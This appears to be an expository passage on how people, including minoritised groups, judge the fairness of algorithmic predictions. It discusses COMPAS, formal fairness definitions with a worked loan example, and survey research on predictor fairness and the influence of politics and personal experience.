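# How minoritised groups judge the fairness of automated decisions

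## Predictors, formal fairness and perceived fairness

Courts, banks and employers use statistical models to predict whether a person will commit another crime, repay a loan or do well in a job. Researchers study the fairness of these predictions in two separate ways. Computer scientists define fairness as a mathematical condition on a model, which anyone with the right data can check. Other researchers ask people how fair they think the predictions are, and call what people report perceived fairness. People's judgments can differ from the mathematical result. They also differ from one person to another, which may be partly because of how society has treated people and what they have personally experienced.

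Most of what researchers know about perceived fairness comes from a narrow range of countries. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies, of which 23 took place in the United States and almost all in Western democracies. Eleven concerned criminal justice, mostly the prediction of risk before trial, where one tool has dominated the discussion.

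### The COMPAS tool

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial risk assessment that Northpointe, a US company now called equivant, first developed in 1998. Broward County, Florida, adopted it in 2008 to relieve its crowded jails. According to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the US non-profit newsroom ProPublica, nearly everyone arrested there received a score soon after booking, and the judge who decided on bail saw it.

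COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and staff fill in others from criminal records. The questions cover past offences, whether a parent ever went to jail, how many friends take illegal drugs and how often the defendant got into fights at school. None is about race. A defendant awaiting trial receives at least three scores from 1 to 10, for reoffending, violence and failing to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Each score is a rank within a comparison group of offenders, not a probability. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that a person with a 4 looks less risky than 60 per cent of that group.

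The guide also gives the form of the sum behind the violence score:

risk = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The company set each weight, w, according to how strongly that item correlated with later violent offences in its data. Age has a large effect on the score. The guide describes a hypothetical man of 51, first arrested at 33, with five earlier arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences. He scores 3, which is low. A man of 25 with the same record, but first arrested at 16, scores 8.

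ProPublica opened its investigation with two people the tool had scored. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter worth $80 with a friend. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old, had shoplifted tools worth $86.35 and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Borden got an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

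It is unclear how much the score affected Borden's case. The judge raised her bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and she spent two nights in jail. The judge could not recall whether the scores had influenced him and said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. The effect was clearer in Wisconsin, where a judge who had seen Paul Zilly's scores rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and sentenced him to two years in state prison. At a later hearing, the judge said he would probably have given Zilly 18 months without COMPAS.

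Florida courts still vary in their use of such tools. OPPAGA's *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), a review by the state legislature's research office, reports that judges in 11 counties decide on release without risk-assessment information from their county's pretrial programme.

### Predictors and models

A predictor is an input variable that a model uses, such as the number of prior arrests. The model is the whole system that turns predictors into a score or a decision. Researchers ask people about both, and a person's answer about one cannot be assumed to apply to the other. Someone may find every predictor acceptable but reject the model because it makes too many mistakes, or dislike a predictor but tolerate the model because the alternative is a judge's intuition.

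In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked about predictors. They surveyed 576 people in a series of online surveys in 2017. They described bail decisions in Broward County, named a topic from the COMPAS questionnaire and gave a sample question, such as "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?" The ten topics ranged from current charges to the quality of the defendant's social life. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked about a model. Their 716 participants, some White and some from racial minority groups, read about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants, and judged its fairness and whether they would trust it.

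In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which answered a January 2018 journal article, the company equivant stated that the COMPAS risk assessment has only six inputs and that the rest of the 137 items measure needs, such as drug treatment. Northpointe's guide supports this at least in part. It does not list neighbourhood safety or social life among the main factors for the two reoffending scales, and it states that the violence score leaves out the current offence. So some of the people whom Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed were probably judging the use of information that the scores did not include. Their moral judgement is no less real, but it is evidence about predictors more than about COMPAS as Broward County ran it.

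COMPAS also includes several models. ProPublica analysed the scores for reoffending and for violence, but the company sells a separate scale for release before trial. The company's researchers built it using data on 2,831 felony defendants from Kent County, Michigan, according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019).

Race can affect the score even though the questionnaire omits it, because other predictors can carry information about race. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts discrimination, and a predictor that carries information about such an attribute is called a proxy. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, told ProPublica that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that dropping them reduces accuracy. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) traces much of the dispute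 over risk assessment to these proxies. People also object to many other predictors for reasons unrelated to any protected attribute.

### Group membership and lived experience

A minoritised group is a group that a society gives less power, whatever its size. Women are a minoritised group in many settings. Black defendants in the sample for ProPublica's main analysis also belonged to a minoritised group, although they were a slight majority of that sample (3,175 of 6,172). Lived experience is what a person knows from having gone through something.

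Researchers often conflate three facts about a respondent that can occur separately: belonging to a minoritised group, having suffered discrimination, and having been through the decision in question, such as a bail hearing or a loan application. Vernon Prater, for example, has received a COMPAS score but is white. A Black accountant who fills in an online survey about bail may never have had a bail hearing, and may or may not have faced discrimination at a bank or at work.

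Lima and colleagues compared participants by racial identity. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) lists several influences on fairness judgements, including trust in institutions, expectations about the field and prior experience, for example of discrimination. If a study records only race and finds a gap between groups, any of these could explain it. If it finds no gap, the judgements of people with and without the relevant experience may have cancelled out within each group.

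### What people judge when they judge fairness

Research on justice in organisations supplies the usual vocabulary. Distributive fairness concerns the outcomes: who gets what, and whether this fits a norm such as equality, need or desert. In the bail case a survey item might read "How fair is it that this defendant stays in jail until trial?" Procedural fairness concerns the way the decision comes about, including whether the process is consistent, impartial and open. The item in the first pilot survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues is procedural. Respondents rated on a seven-point scale their agreement that "It is fair to determine if a person can be released on bail" from information about a given predictor. Interpersonal fairness concerns the respect that the person receives. An item for it might be "The people who handled my case treated me with respect." (The first and last of these items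 are illustrations, not wording from a study.)

A decision subject, the person about whom the decision is made, can judge from memory whether they were treated with respect, while a bystander has to imagine the hearing. Survey experiments with invented cases therefore measure interpersonal fairness less well than the other two kinds, and lived experience of the process is likely to matter more for judging it.

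Studies use these labels differently. Lindermayr and colleagues use "interactional justice" to cover both respectful treatment and adequate explanation. Starke and colleagues treat explanation as a separate, informational kind of fairness, and define interpersonal fairness as respect for privacy and no use of protected data. Whether race may be an input is therefore a question of interpersonal fairness under their definition, but some computer scientists call it "procedural fairness". When two studies disagree about "procedural fairness", it helps to compare their survey items first.

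### The formal definitions

Starke and colleagues cite a review in which Verma and Rubin sorted more than 20 formal definitions into three families: statistical measures, measures of similarity between individuals, and causal definitions, which use a model of how an attribute such as race affects the decision. Six definitions are enough to follow most of the research on perceived fairness. Below, a lender's model decides on loans. X stands for an applicant's predictors and G for the applicant's group. Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 if the model approves the loan; each is otherwise 0. P(A | B) is the probability of A among people for whom B is true.

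Fairness through unawareness means that the model does not use the protected attribute:

Ŷ = f(X), where X does not contain G

COMPAS meets this condition for race. Yet ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after controlling for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and sex. Proxies for race could produce such a gap.

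Demographic parity requires the same rate of approval in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)

Nothing in this formula refers to who would repay. Equalised odds brings that in. Among people who would repay, the approval rate must be the same in both groups, and likewise among people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Predictive parity turns the condition round. It starts from the people whom the model approved and asks how many of them repay:

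P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b)

Calibration is the same idea for a model that gives a score S instead of a yes or no. At every score s, the same share of each group must repay:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b)

COMPAS is an example of calibration failing by sex rather than race. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 47.5 per cent of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, against 61.2 per cent of men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use. Using it might have brought the two figures closer, but would have violated unawareness because the model would have had to use the defendant's sex.

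Individual fairness leaves groups aside and requires that similar people get similar treatment. If d measures how different two applicants are and D how differently the model treats them, then for any two applicants

D(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ d(x₁, x₂)

where f(x) is now the applicant's chance of approval. All the difficulty sits in d. By the value of what they stole, Borden and Prater were nearly identical. By age they were far apart, and by criminal record they were far apart in the opposite direction. Someone has to decide which of these differences may count, and that is much the same question as which predictors are fair to use.

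### A worked example

Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B apply for a loan. In group A, 60 would repay, and in group B, 40 would. In both groups, the model approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Repayers with a loan | 48 | 32 |
| Defaulters with a loan | 8 | 12 |
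| All loans | 56 | 44 |
| Share of loans that borrowers repay | 86% | 73% |

Equalised odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails, with 56 approvals against 44. Predictive parity fails as well, since 48 of 56 borrowers in A repay but only 32 of 44 in B. (Individual fairness cannot be read off the table, which contains no individuals.)

The failures are not an accident of the numbers. Write p for the share of a group that would repay, t for the share of repayers whom the model approves and u for the share of defaulters whom it approves. The approval rate is then p × t + (1 − p) × u. If t and u are the same in both groups, the gap in approvals is

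(p in A − p in B) × (t − u) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

or 12 loans in a hundred. It vanishes only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if t equals u, in which case repayers and defaulters have the same chance of a loan and the model is useless. For predictive parity, look at the odds that a borrower repays:

p ÷ (1 − p) × t ÷ u

This gives 6 to 1 in A and about 2.7 to 1 in B. Again, the two ratios are equal only if p is the same in A and B, except in extreme cases such as a model that never approves a defaulter.

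The lender can fix either failure, but only by breaking equalised odds. If it wants 50 approvals in each group, it could withdraw six loans in A at random and grant six of the refused applications in B at random. People who would repay then have a 71 per cent chance of a loan in A and an 82 per cent chance in B. If it instead wants 86 per cent of borrowers in B to repay, while still lending to the same 32 good borrowers there, it can approve only about 5 of B's 60 defaulters, or 9 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of the defaulters in A.

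### Why no single definition settles the matter

The dispute over COMPAS involves the same arithmetic. ProPublica followed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The percentages below are calculated from its published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
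| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Got a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Got a medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Got a low score, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have a medium or high score as white defendants who did not reoffend. That is a failure of equalised odds. Northpointe, describing the same table, answered that the tool was unbiased because its predictions were correct at roughly the same rate for both groups, which is close to predictive parity. Barenstein (2019) recounts in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the dispute prompted theoretical work by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues, which showed that some of the most popular fairness goals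 cannot all hold at once. The exceptions are cases like those in the loan example, such as equal base rates or perfect prediction.

Barenstein also found an error in ProPublica's dataset, which matters because so many researchers have tested their methods on it. ProPublica dropped people whom it could not follow for two years, unless they had already reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the dataset. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent and changes the share of flagged defendants who reoffended. It does not change the share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score, because that figure excludes reoffenders, so the correction does not undermine ProPublica's central complaint.

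The definitions of fairness protect different people, so better data would not settle the disagreement. A judge wants a score to mean the same thing for every defendant, which calibration ensures. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labelled. ProPublica made this point when it replied to the company that the test looks different to the people it wrongly classifies as future criminals. Choosing between these interests is a moral decision that more mathematics would not settle.

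In the COMPAS data, Y records arrests, and police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime. If they arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the reoffending rates of 51 and 39 per cent partly measure policing, and neither equalised odds nor calibration corrects for this. Lima and colleagues add that heavier policing means the algorithm assesses more members of a disadvantaged group. That group would then bear more of the algorithm's mistakes, even with equal accuracy for every race. The loan example has the same weakness, because it assumes that 60 people in A and 40 in B would repay and does not explain how the difference arose.

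Finally, the formulas cover only part of what people mean by fair. Lindermayr and colleagues liken demographic parity to distributive fairness but warn that formal measures may miss respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. Researchers who ask people to choose between the definitions also leave these things out, unless they add them to the question. COMPAS defendants had reason to care about these things. ProPublica reported that defendants rarely had an opportunity to challenge their assessments and that the company kept its calculations secret. Zilly complained that his score took no account of his efforts to get off drugs and be more available for his son. A model could satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds or calibration without addressing that complaint.

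## How people decide whether a predictor is fair to use

Some people object to what a score leaves out, as Paul Zilly did with his COMPAS score, and others object to what it uses, such as a defendant's school grades or a parent's arrest. Only six of the 39 studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed in 2021 examined how fair people find a model's inputs.

In their 2018 bail surveys, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues proposed that people judge a predictor in two stages, an explanation that later researchers have tested. In this account, a person first assesses the predictor on eight "latent properties", such as whether it is relevant or private. The person then weighs these assessments to decide whether the predictor is fair to use, perhaps without noticing either step.

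Two people may disagree about whether school grades are a fair predictor because they differ over whether bad grades lead to crime, a question that evidence could help settle. Or they may agree that a teenager has little control over his grades but differ over how much that should count.

### The eight latent properties

The researchers illustrated each property with a question from the COMPAS questionnaire.

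| Property | What a high rating means | COMPAS question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Someone can assess the information reliably | "Do you think that a hungry person has a right to steal?" |
| Relevance | The information is relevant to the bail decision | "What were your usual grades in high school?" |
| Privacy | The information is private | "Did you use heroin, cocaine, crack, or meth as a juvenile?" |
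| Volitionality | A person can change it by choice | "Was your father or mother ever arrested?" |
| Causes outcome | It can cause the person to breach bail | "Are you currently charged with a misdemeanor, non-violent felony or violent felony?" |
| Causes vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" |
| Causes disparity in outcomes | Using it can harm groups that the law protects | "Is there much crime in your neighborhood?" |
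| Caused by sensitive group membership | Belonging to a protected group can cause it | "How many of your friends have ever been arrested?" |

Reliability, relevance and privacy come from legal rules of evidence, since courts exclude evidence that is unreliable, irrelevant or obtained through an illegal search. Volitionality comes from luck egalitarianism, the philosophical view that people should answer for their choices but not for their bad luck, such as having a father who was arrested.

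Using a predictor can create a vicious cycle. Suppose courts are harsher on defendants whose friends have criminal records. These defendants spend longer in prison, and their own records then count against their friends, who also face harsher treatment.

Disparity in outcomes and sensitive group membership both concern discrimination. The first is about how a model's use of a predictor affects a protected group, while the second is about whether belonging to that group affects the predictor's value. As an example of the second, if police make more arrests in Black neighbourhoods, a Black defendant will tend to have more friends who have been arrested, whatever those friends have done.

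### The bail surveys

In a pilot survey, respondents rated ten predictors and then picked their reasons from the eight properties or wrote in their own. They cited relevance in 74 per cent of responses, and reliability and whether the predictor causes the outcome in more than 40 per cent each. At least 15 per cent of respondents used each property, and fewer than 3 per cent wrote in another reason.

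The main survey had two US samples. One was 196 experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The other was 380 people whom a survey company recruited to resemble the national population. Everyone rated the ten predictors for fairness from 1 to 7 and rated each one on the eight properties, with the two tasks in random order. Asking both kinds of question together could have distorted the answers, so the researchers ran another pilot without the fairness question, and the property ratings were nearly the same.

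White respondents made up 76 per cent of the crowdworkers and 71 per cent of the larger, census-matched sample, compared with 61 per cent of the US population. The published percentages imply that about 18 of the crowdworkers and 46 people in the census-matched sample were Black. The researchers reported respondents' race, sex, education and politics, but not whether any of them had been through a bail hearing.

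These are the crowdworkers' verdicts. The percentages leave out neutral answers.

| Predictor | Mean rating | Fair | Unfair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 95% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 6.37 | 94% | 3% | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 68% | 24% | 0.28 |
| Stability of job and living situation | 4.49 | 62% | 29% | 0.20 |
| Personality | 3.87 | 46% | 44% | 0.14 |
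| Criminal attitudes | 3.63 | 40% | 51% | 0.15 |
| Neighbourhood safety | 3.14 | 30% | 64% | 0.25 |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 26% | 67% | 0.27 |
| Quality of social life and free time | 2.70 | 23% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Education and school behaviour | 2.70 | 21% | 71% | 0.29 |

The agreement figure comes from Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares who answered fair, neutral and unfair, then

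agreement = 1 + (p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) ÷ log 3

The agreement score equals 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the answers split evenly three ways. For personality, the shares of the three answers are 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44, which gives a score of 0.14.

A majority of the crowdworkers judged five of the ten predictors unfair, though the majority was slim for criminal attitudes. None of the ten is a protected attribute. The census-matched sample ranked the predictors similarly, but its members agreed less with one another and were more likely to call a predictor fair.

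### From eight ratings to a verdict

To test the second stage, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tried to predict each verdict from the same person's property ratings. They used logistic regression, which adds up the ratings with a weight, b, on each:

log(odds of "fair") = b₀ + b₁ × reliability + b₂ × relevance + … + b₈ × caused by group membership

The researchers estimated the regression's weights on a random half of the answers, used them to predict the verdicts in the other half, and repeated this five times. The predictions were right for about 88 per cent of the crowdworkers' verdicts and 87 per cent of the census-matched sample's. Based on the published counts, always guessing "fair" would be right for about 57 per cent of the crowdworkers' verdicts, counting neutral answers as fair, as the researchers did. Most errors were on middling ratings. The regression misclassified 1 per cent of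 predictors rated 7, but about a third of those rated 3 or 4.

The regression uses the same weights for everyone, and it was right at least 80 per cent of the time for more than 85 per cent of the crowdworkers. If people weighed the properties in very different ways, it would have failed for many of them.

Relevance had by far the largest weight. Each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" verdict by 2.47, with the other ratings held constant. A person with an even chance of calling a predictor fair would have a 71 per cent chance if they rated its relevance one point higher. The multipliers were 1.29 for causing the outcome, 1.27 for reliability and 1.18 for volitionality. Higher ratings for vicious cycles and privacy lowered the odds, with multipliers of 0.84 and 0.95 respectively.

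The two properties about discrimination, disparity in outcomes (multiplier 0.95) and sensitive group membership (1.03), did not reach statistical significance. Both multipliers are close to 1, the value for no effect. These results do not show that respondents were indifferent to discrimination. Privacy has the same multiplier as disparity and only just reached significance (p = 0.049), so the two results barely differ. The properties also overlap. Someone who thinks that asking about neighbourhood crime harms Black defendants may also rate the question as irrelevant or as part of a vicious cycle, and the effect would then appear in the weights for those properties.

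Respondents may also not foresee the harm. For a companion study, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues asked 200 crowdworkers whether each of nine predictors from ProPublica's data was fair to use, whether it was fair if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made one group, such as African Americans, more likely to get a false high-risk prediction. Support fell sharply in the last case, so people did object to disparity once the researchers described it. Asking the questions one after another may have encouraged people to change their answers, and the researchers excluded the few workers (under 5 per cent) whose opinions moved in the opposite direction. The fall is probably real, but the figures may slightly overstate it.

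### Where the disagreement comes from

Respondents disagreed most about causes. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked them whether each predictor causes the outcome, a vicious cycle or a disparity, whether group membership causes the predictor, and whether a person can change it. Agreement on these questions was below 0.5 for every predictor. On the two questions about discrimination, it was below 0.2. Respondents agreed much more about the relevance, reliability and privacy of at least some predictors.

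The researchers then compared the spread of the predicted verdicts with that of the real ones. The regression gives everyone the same weights, so its predictions for two people can differ only if they rated the properties differently. The predicted verdicts were about as divided as the real ones, which suggests that people mostly weigh the properties in the same way but disagree about which predictors have them.

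Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found this encouraging because better data on causes might bring people's assessments closer together, and their verdicts would then converge too. That seems plausible for some of the disputes. Researchers can measure whether defendants with unstable jobs breach bail more often, though it is harder to show that the job is the cause. But whether people think that belonging to a racial group can cause a person's friends to have arrest records depends partly on what they believe about policing, and those who have seen policing at close range may know things that others do not. Relevance, which influences their verdicts most, is not obviously a factual matter.

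### Relevance and accuracy in six domains

Albach's (2021) master's thesis, *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, looked beyond bail and addressed the vagueness of the term "relevance". Albach and Wright (2021) also published the work as a conference paper with the same title. Their surveys covered bail, child protection, hospital care, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. Some of the predictors came from real tools, such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child protection staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports to investigate.

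In all, 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers took part between November 2019 and June 2020. Of these, 68 per cent were white, 20 per cent Asian, 8 per cent Black and 6 per cent Hispanic. In the first main survey, 485 workers each rated the predictors for one domain, using the eight properties from 2018.

People disagreed about fairness here too. Agreement passed 0.5 for only 10 of the 56 predictors, and half of those concerned loans. Yet the property ratings again predicted people's fairness judgements, with accuracy ranging from 78 per cent for unemployment aid to 88 per cent for loans. Accuracy for bail was 83 per cent, lower than in the 2018 study, possibly because the new data were noisier. Surprisingly, weights from one domain also predicted judgements in the others, with an average accuracy of about 80 per cent, so people seem to reason about loan applications much as they reason about bail.

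Albach found that relevance alone usually predicted verdicts better than the other seven properties combined, and the same was true of the 2018 data. The result could be trivial, because people may call a predictor relevant when they only mean that it is fair. But they may instead mean that it makes the decision more accurate.

Two further surveys were designed to separate these meanings. In one, 585 workers rated the other seven properties and, in place of relevance, whether using the information would make the decisions more accurate. In the other, 592 workers rated only the seven properties. With the accuracy statement, the full set of ratings predicted verdicts somewhat less well in every domain except hospital care, so some people had probably been using "relevant" to mean "fair". But the accuracy rating on its own still predicted verdicts better than the other seven properties in most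 domains. Removing relevance altogether gave more weight to reliability and to causing the outcome, but the seven properties predicted verdicts hardly any better. Albach concluded that people mainly consider whether a predictor makes decisions more accurate.

This is good evidence that the two beliefs are correlated, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. The same people gave both ratings in one sitting, and a person who dislikes a predictor may assume it does not work. In the companion study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, workers' support for a predictor rose only slightly if it improved accuracy, much less than it fell if the predictor created a disparity.

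### Accurate but still unfair

A national survey gives more reason to doubt that people judge a predictor fair just because it improves accuracy. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) reports a February 2019 survey of 1,095 US adults about 16 kinds of personal data that a car insurer might use and 16 that a lender might use. Everyone read that the company's statistical analysis had found that each kind of data predicted insurance claims or unpaid loans. If improving accuracy were enough, most people should have accepted most of the data.

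About three-quarters of respondents thought it unfair for an insurer to use a person's grocery purchase records. Their judgements also depended heavily on the purpose. Three-quarters thought it fair to use speeding tickets for car insurance, but only 33 per cent thought it fair to use them for lending. For credit reports, 68 per cent approved of their use in lending and 36 per cent in car insurance.

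Kiviat also asked people to explain some of their answers in their own words, which helps check the list of properties that researchers had drawn up in advance. People who approved of a predictor mostly said that it was related to the outcome. They seldom relied on the statistics and usually supplied an explanation, such as that someone who pays the television bill will probably pay back a loan. This fits the importance of relevance in the earlier surveys and suggests that people believe a predictor is accurate when they can see why it would work. Some respondents who had no such explanation denied that the correlation existed.

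People mainly objected to putting morally different cases into the same category, a concern that the eight properties capture only in part. For example, someone may have moved house often because of evictions or because of military transfers, and a count of addresses treats both alike. For lending, 36 per cent of respondents called that predictor fair and 37 per cent called it unfair. People raised the same objection to using driving at night as a predictor. One respondent pointed out that "a person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer".

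Volitionality explains some of these objections, since many respondents mentioned circumstances that people cannot control. But the respondent who moved often when young and never missed a loan payment was complaining that a pattern true of the group was uninformative about them as an individual, not that they had lacked a choice. This complaint is partly about accuracy, but better average accuracy would not resolve it.

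More recently, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, surveyed 999 Dutch adults, whom they describe by age, sex, education and income. Some Dutch car insurers had charged more to people whose house number included a letter, such as 10A. Respondents found nearly all such practices unfair. Only two predictors scored above the midpoint of the fairness scale: how a person drives, as measured by a tracker in the car, and the car's maximum speed.

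Respondents tended to call a predictor fairer if they thought customers could influence the premium through it, and unfair if they saw no logic in it. The item on logic has the same weakness as relevance, because people may say "I find it logical" to express approval. Influence alone does not make a predictor seem fair, since respondents thought it unfair to base premiums on a step counter, which records behaviour that most people can change. Kiviat similarly found that web browsing and social media posts ranked about as low for fairness as race and sex.

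### What fairness through unawareness leaves in

Fairness through unawareness removes only the protected attribute from a model. It would allow all ten predictors in the 2018 bail surveys, including the five that most crowdworkers rejected. The definition matches part of what people want, since race, sex and age got the least support among the nine predictors in the companion study. But the law either permits or prohibits a predictor, whereas people's answers form a scale, with current charges and prior offences at the top and a defendant's juvenile record in the middle.

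Leaving out a sensitive attribute such as gender may not prevent discrimination, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) shows that an insurance price calculated without gender still discriminated indirectly in simulated data where smoking was related to gender. A customer who objects to pricing by gender would have reason to object to this price too, but would not discover the problem from a list of inputs.

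A company could go further and drop every predictor that most people consider unfair. This would usually make the model less accurate. Albach argues that people would then find it less fair, but this does not quite follow, because the surveys linked accuracy to the fairness of single predictors. People may accept a less accurate model to avoid inputs they resent.

### Limits of the two-stage account

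The sample questions may have affected the ratings. In the bail surveys, respondents judged "personality" after reading a question about whether the defendant can "sweet talk" people, and "criminal attitudes" after one about whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Some respondents may have rejected a silly question rather than the topic.

Respondents also judged predictors one at a time, without knowing how a model would use them. A model could count age for or against a defendant, and could give it a large or small weight. People might well accept a predictor with a tiny weight but reject the same predictor if it decided the case. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) proposes a measure that also covers the decision process, using estimates of how much each predictor contributes to a model's decisions. People's opinions can also change as they learn more, which *Algorithmic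 Fairness* (2025) describes as a practical obstacle to building their judgements into a model.

The respondents had no bail, loan or insurance decision at stake, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge differently when they deal with a real system. They also expect the weights to vary between societies. The weights may vary between groups within a society too. In samples that are about 70 per cent white, a single set of weights mostly describes how white respondents reason, and it can predict well overall while fitting a small group badly. When Albach removed the white respondents, perceived accuracy was no longer the strongest factor in the hospital domain.

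## What surveys show about group membership and personal experience

Researchers must ask about both group membership and personal experience to tell whether either changes how people judge predictors. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) asked about both in a survey about bail, reported in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*.

### The 2022 bail survey

In December 2021 the researchers recruited US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They kept 329 of the 363 people who answered, excluding those who failed an attention check, skipped the personal questions or gave their politics as "other". Everyone read about bail decisions made with a tool like COMPAS and rated eight predictors from ProPublica's data. The question and the seven-point scale were the same as in the 2018 surveys.

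Respondents then answered questions about five experiences. About 7 per cent had heard of COMPAS, 8 per cent had worked or studied in a field related to law or crime, and 23 per cent had a close friend or relative who had done so. The share who had served on a jury was also 23 per cent, and 15 per cent, or about 48 people, had attended a bail hearing. These shares are probably higher than in an ordinary online sample, because the researchers recruited extra people who had told Prolific that they had been jurors, victims of crime or prisoners. They also recruited extra conservatives and men.

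The survey did not oversample racial minorities. Its respondents were 73.6 per cent white, 10.3 per cent Asian, 7.6 per cent Hispanic and 5.8 per cent Black (about 19 people).

### Two opposite predictions

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested two rival ideas about how disadvantaged groups would respond. One was group-justifying behaviour, in which people defend the interests of their own group. If so, women would object more than men to gender as a predictor, people of colour more than white people to race, and the young more than the old to age. The researchers treated these groups as disadvantaged because their members tend to get higher COMPAS risk scores.

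The other idea, from system justification theory in psychology, is that people want to see existing arrangements as fair, and that members of disadvantaged groups sometimes share this wish, even accepting negative stereotypes about themselves. If so, women would rate gender as a fairer predictor than men do, and disadvantaged racial and age groups would rate race and age as fairer predictors than other groups do.

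The researchers used linear regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers a rating while holding the others constant:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × political leaning + b₂ × white + b₃ × attended a bail hearing + …

Political leaning runs from 0 (very liberal) to 4 (very conservative). The variable "white" is 1 for white respondents and 0 for everyone else, so b₂ is the gap between the two groups. The table gives the main coefficients in points on the seven-point scale, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05.

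| Predictor | Attended a bail hearing | One step more conservative | White | Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | −0.26 | 0.24* | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| Number of prior offences | −0.32 | 0.21* | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Description of current charge | 0.03 | 0.21* | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Degree of current charge | −0.11 | 0.21* | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Juvenile felonies | −0.82* | 0.35* | −0.41 | 0.18 |
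| Juvenile misdemeanours | −0.70* | 0.41* | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| Age | 0.05 | 0.22* | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Gender | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Race | −0.13 | 0.19* | 0.05 | 0.27* |

The results supported neither prediction. White respondents rated race as a predictor 0.05 points higher than others did, and men rated gender 0.08 points higher. Each step up in age bracket raised the rating of age by 0.11 points. All three differences are in the direction of group-justifying behaviour, but none is statistically significant.

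The survey may have been poorly suited to detecting either behaviour. Respondents rated race so low as a predictor that one group could hardly rate it much lower than another. For a very liberal respondent aged 18 to 24 who is neither white nor a man and has no degree and none of the five experiences, the regression predicts a rating of 1.08 on a scale that starts at 1. For gender, it is unclear which answer would serve women's interests. COMPAS overstated women's risk compared with men's, so a model that used a defendant's sex could give women lower scores, and a woman who wanted to protect other women might reasonably call gender a fair predictor.

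### Politics

Political leaning had the most consistent association with the fairness ratings. The average rating rose by 0.24 points with each step towards conservatism, or about one point between the two extremes. The association was significant for every predictor except gender, and was largest for juvenile offences. Liberals and conservatives still ranked the eight predictors in nearly the same order, so they disagreed more about how fair it is to use this information at all than about which information is fairest.

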